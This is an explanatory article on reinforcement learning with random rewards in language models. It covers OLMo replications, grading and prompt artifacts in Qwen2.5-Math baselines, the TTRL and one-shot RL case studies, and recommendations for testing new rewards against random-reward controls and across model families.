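The run that rose from 20.5% to 68.5% used no mathematics problems in training. When the researchers also removed the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Memorized test questions can't easily explain the gain, since the test problems were new too. But OLMo-2's mid-training had included this type of problem, so familiarity with the task may have contributed.

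In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues tested whether a model's own answers explained how much it gained. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs. On answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On answers from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The best run reached 80.0%. Since both models learned from the same answers, the accuracy of those answers can't explain why the later one gained more. The training used no clipping, which is further evidence that random rewards can help without it.

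Still, only one of the researchers' six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later model's score changed more, in either direction, when both models trained on the earlier model's answers. The tests did not establish that the later model improved more often.

Scoring is a bigger problem. The earlier model often answered a question and then invented another, and the grader could take a number from the invented question. When the researchers ignored everything after the first answer, the earlier model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, well above the later model's 14.5%. Its low score was largely due to how it presented its answers, rather than an inability to answer the questions. Scoring also affects the successful runs, since all 15 that finished at 50% or above fell below 50% under a stricter grader that accepted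 only the requested answer format, and 11 fell to zero.

These results show that random rewards can improve an OLMo model, but they agree quite well with the original finding if it means only that random rewards usually don't. The OLMo2-7B that Shao and colleagues used had been through mid-training, so the checkpoint from the end of that stage is the closest comparison. Only 3 of its 32 runs on real problems gained more than 10 points, while 15 finished at 5% or lower. A researcher who did a single run would have had about a 9% chance of seeing a gain that large.

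The two set-ups also differ in ways that probably affect how often such lucky runs occur. Mao and colleagues used school-level word problems with short answers instead of competition mathematics. Each of their updates used four rollouts for one question, compared with 128 rollouts per update in the original experiment. Their learning rate was 60 times as high, although they trained only a small set of added weights. Small batches and high learning rates let chance change a model a lot, for better or worse. In an earlier set of 30 runs, five of the 15 with four rollouts per question gained more than 10 points, and none of the 15 with eight did, though a larger exploratory sweep showed no such difference.

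Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved consistently across seeds in the original experiment, so occasional lucky runs don't explain its gains. The model families also differed in the new set-up. With random tokens in place of problems, four of eight Qwen2.5-7B runs gained more than 10 points, and the average rose by about 6. Only one of eight Llama 3.1 8B runs gained that much, and the average fell by about 9.

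## Testing on several model families, and rereading the Qwen results

If random rewards can add 21 points to a Qwen model's score, a similar gain from a new training method is poor evidence that the method works. Shao and colleagues therefore wrote in their June 2025 abstract that future RLVR research "should possibly be validated on diverse models". Later in the paper, they dropped the "possibly" and called this a "practical warning", and in the discussion they also recommended comparing new methods with format and random rewards.

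By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had dropped the hedge. In the revised abstract, they stress "the importance of validating RL methods across diverse models" and add that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any genuine improvement in capability. In their lay summary for ICML, they recommend using spurious-reward baselines "as diagnostic controls". They had already made this recommendation at the end of the main text, but the summary is for general readers. In slides on the project, they also ask for more transparency about training data.

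Notices for talks on the work emphasize different parts of it. The notice for Li's own talk, Cohere Labs' *Stella Li, PhD Student* (2025), presents the gains on Qwen2.5-Math as a surprising finding and doesn't mention Llama or OLMo. MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR*, a notice for a talk by an unnamed University of Washington speaker, starts from the risk of generalizing from one model family and concludes that "the model is special, not the method". This is a fair summary of the random-reward result but too broad as a general rule, because ground-truth rewards also improved models from other families, OLMo2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

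### What each comparison can rule out

The argument for the recommendation has four steps:

1. Random rewards add about 21 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500.
2. A gain of that size on this model therefore doesn't show that a new reward carried any information about which answers were right.
3. The same spurious rewards do little for Llama and OLMo models, or harm them.
4. Anyone who claims that a new reward works in general therefore needs results from other families, and a random-reward run to compare them with.

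For the random-reward comparison, researchers train the same model again with a coin flip in place of the new reward and everything else unchanged. Only the difference between the two runs can then be attributed to information in the new reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even ground-truth rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. Majority vote beat the random reward by 5.7 points, and training on a single correctly labelled problem beat it by 4.6. With 500 test questions, a gap of 4.6 points is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

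A new reward that does no better than the random one on Qwen may still be informative. Majority vote, for example, worked as well as ground truth on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The runs with the new and random rewards also need to be the same length, because the format reward was ahead of the random reward at step 150 and behind it at step 300.

The random-reward run also can't show what improved, because a useful habit, a memorized answer or a more readable answer can each raise the score. Telling these apart requires other tests, such as evaluating the model on freshly generated problems, as Wu and colleagues did.

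If a method that improves Qwen also improves Llama, a Qwen-specific habit can't be the whole explanation. A failure on Llama is harder to interpret, since the method may be bad, the model may be too weak to benefit, or the training settings may not suit it. Other families also need their own random-reward runs. Mao and colleagues saw random rewards help some OLMo checkpoints, so a gain on OLMo isn't automatically evidence that a new reward works.

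### Two earlier methods on other models

Shao and colleagues cite ten papers whose conclusions rest largely on experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They chose two recent methods as case studies and ran them on all ten of their models.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo and colleagues, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. It takes its labels from a majority vote, as in the main experiment, but updates them as the model changes. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for the majority-vote reward.

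One-shot RL, from Wang and colleagues, trains a model on a single problem with its correct answer. (Yiping Wang, the first author of that work, is also an author of *Spurious Rewards*.)

Both methods produced strong gains on Qwen models, comparable to those from ground-truth rewards, but usually produced none on the other families. One-shot RL added 26.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, but no more than 0.4 on OLMo2-7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

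These tests may have been unfair to the methods. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues used the original settings on every model because they lacked the computing power to search extensively for better ones. For one-shot RL, they trained every model on the same problem, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that different models might need different ones. Shao and colleagues also left out the entropy loss, an extra term in the training objective that Wang and colleagues had found could improve the results.

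These choices can matter a great deal. The official one-shot checkpoint for Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.2%, a gain of 29.6 points, while the gain in the new test was 13.2 points. The new test therefore reproduced less than half of the gain on a model where the method does work, and a similar shortfall could have hidden a moderate gain on Llama or OLMo. The case study shows that one-shot RL doesn't transfer easily to those models with the same problem and settings, but it doesn't rule out that the method can work on them.

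TTRL has a weakness that may affect some models more than others. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that most of the noise in its rewards comes from answers with moderate agreement. They also found that calculating advantages relative to the group, as GRPO does, can amplify this noise.

The advantage formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose the most common answer is wrong. If 12 of 16 rollouts give that answer, each gets an advantage of about +0.58, but if only five give it, each gets about +1.48. So each of these rollouts gets a stronger push when the model is less sure of its answer. Yu and colleagues' version of TTRL, which leaves out ambiguous answers and uses advantages of a fixed size, did better than existing versions on three language models. Weaker models such as OLMo2-7B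 may be especially vulnerable to such noise.

The finding casts the most doubt on Qwen-only results from rewards that need no correct answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues, for example, reward a model for its own confidence, which could strengthen existing behaviors much as Shao and colleagues think random rewards do. Rewarding correct answers has also worked on other model families, but a gain over the untrained model on another family doesn't show that a new method of this kind still beats ordinary RLVR there.

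### The dispute over Qwen's starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the size of the Qwen gains. They examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-shot paper. They compared the starting scores reported in these papers with those in Qwen's releases and in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a 2025 study that Prabhu co-wrote. They argue that most of the seven papers understated how good the models were before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model had in a better evaluation.

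For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the disputed scores are 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher one is right and the scores after training stand, every gain shrinks by 14.9 points:

| Training signal | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| One-shot RL | 75.4% | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
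| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

Graphcore Research got a similar result from a rougher estimate using slightly different figures, with about 5 points left for the random reward and none for the format reward. Based on the numbers in the table, the random reward's share of the ground-truth gain falls from 74% to 46%.

The subtraction is valid only if a better evaluation would raise the score before training but not the scores after it. If it raised every score by 15 points, the gains would stay the same. Scores from different set-ups can't show which would happen, and the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged in a June 2025 blog post that different prompts make numbers from different papers less comparable. A direct test would be to score the original and trained models with the same improved evaluation.

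Shao and colleagues came close to such a test when they tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows the model's scores before any training and the share of its answers in a format the grader could read.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
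| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The prompt from *A Sober Look* raised the score by 12.2 points in Shao and colleagues' own evaluation, so the choice of prompt could account for most of the disputed 14.9-point difference. The model did score 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, but that score greatly understates what it can do without training.

The increase in the number of readable answers explains only part of the difference, since the "Math Problem:" prompt raised the score by 6.4 points even though it made fewer answers readable.

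The researchers then trained the model with each prompt, using ground-truth, format and random rewards. With three of the prompts (Qwen's default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo), the model reached similar scores after training, although its starting scores ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. This supports Chandak and colleagues, because a better prompt raised the starting score much more than the final one and so reduced the gain. Shao and colleagues conjecture that prompts bring out some of the behaviours that RLVR brings out easily, and that RLVR can also bring out others.

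With the placeholder Latin in its prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8%, 2 points below what it reached with the default prompt after 300 steps of training on random rewards (70.8%). But Shao and colleagues note that randomly chosen prompts don't always help, so 68.8% is closer to a lucky result than to a fair starting score.

Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples before the question. Chandak and colleagues accept that comparing these with scores from prompts without examples is not entirely fair. But they argue that training which really improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, since those require no training.

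I find the objection to the headline gain convincing, but it doesn't undermine the recommendation. A low starting score inflates the apparent gain from any reward, including a new one someone wants to promote. Comparing two trained models avoids this because the starting score cancels out. The 7.7-point gap between ground-truth and random rewards is the same whether the model started at 49.4% or 64.3%.

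### Small experiments and large training runs

Lambert writes in Interconnects that he had already assumed small-scale RLVR was partly about formatting. He reads the random-reward result as strong support for the "elicitation theory" that training after pretraining mainly draws out useful behaviour the model already has.

But he limits this to the amount of compute that academic groups can afford. He guesses that OpenAI spent 1–3% of the total compute for its o1 model on post-training, and 10–30% for its successor o3, probably near the low end. He expects models to learn new behaviours with far more reinforcement learning, and gives o3's unusual way of searching for information as an early example. He also quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who points out that reinforcement learning taught Go and chess programs to play beyond human level when the reward signal was clean enough.

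Random rewards can't test that argument, because they contain no information about mathematics for a model to learn. Ground-truth rewards do contain such information, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have learned something from them even in the small experiment. During that training, its use of code first rose and then fell as its plain-language reasoning improved, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that it was learning "real knowledge".

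Other evidence is mixed. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews studies in which models without RLVR training narrowed or closed the gap with RLVR models when both got the same number of attempts at each question. This suggests that RLVR mostly made good answers easier to find. But the review also covers methods, including longer training runs, whose gains are hard to reproduce by sampling more answers.

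### Changes in research practice

Calls for stricter testing are easier to document than changes in practice. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* proposes minimum standards for evaluating RLVR, including a contamination check, and Wu and colleagues call for clean benchmarks and more varied models. Later studies of spurious rewards, including those by Chen's and Mao's groups, have used Llama-based and OLMo models. But those studies were designed to examine this finding, so they don't show that researchers who propose new methods now test them on more models.

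The models available for such tests have changed more clearly. The OLMo 3 release includes "RL Zero" versions, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Lambert describes them as controlled experiments for researchers studying this kind of training.

The computing time required probably discourages wider testing. Each run in the original experiment used about 192 processor-hours. Testing a new reward on one Qwen model takes one run, but testing it on three families, with random and ground-truth rewards for comparison, takes nine runs, or about 1,700 processor-hours. Using three random seeds for each of these tests brings the total to nearly 5,200 processor-hours.

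Even a group that trains only one model can use a random-reward run to check its own software. Lambert warns that a faulty answer checker can still change a model's behaviour, in whatever direction the training algorithm favours. On a Qwen model that change may raise the score, so a rising score during training doesn't show that the checker works.
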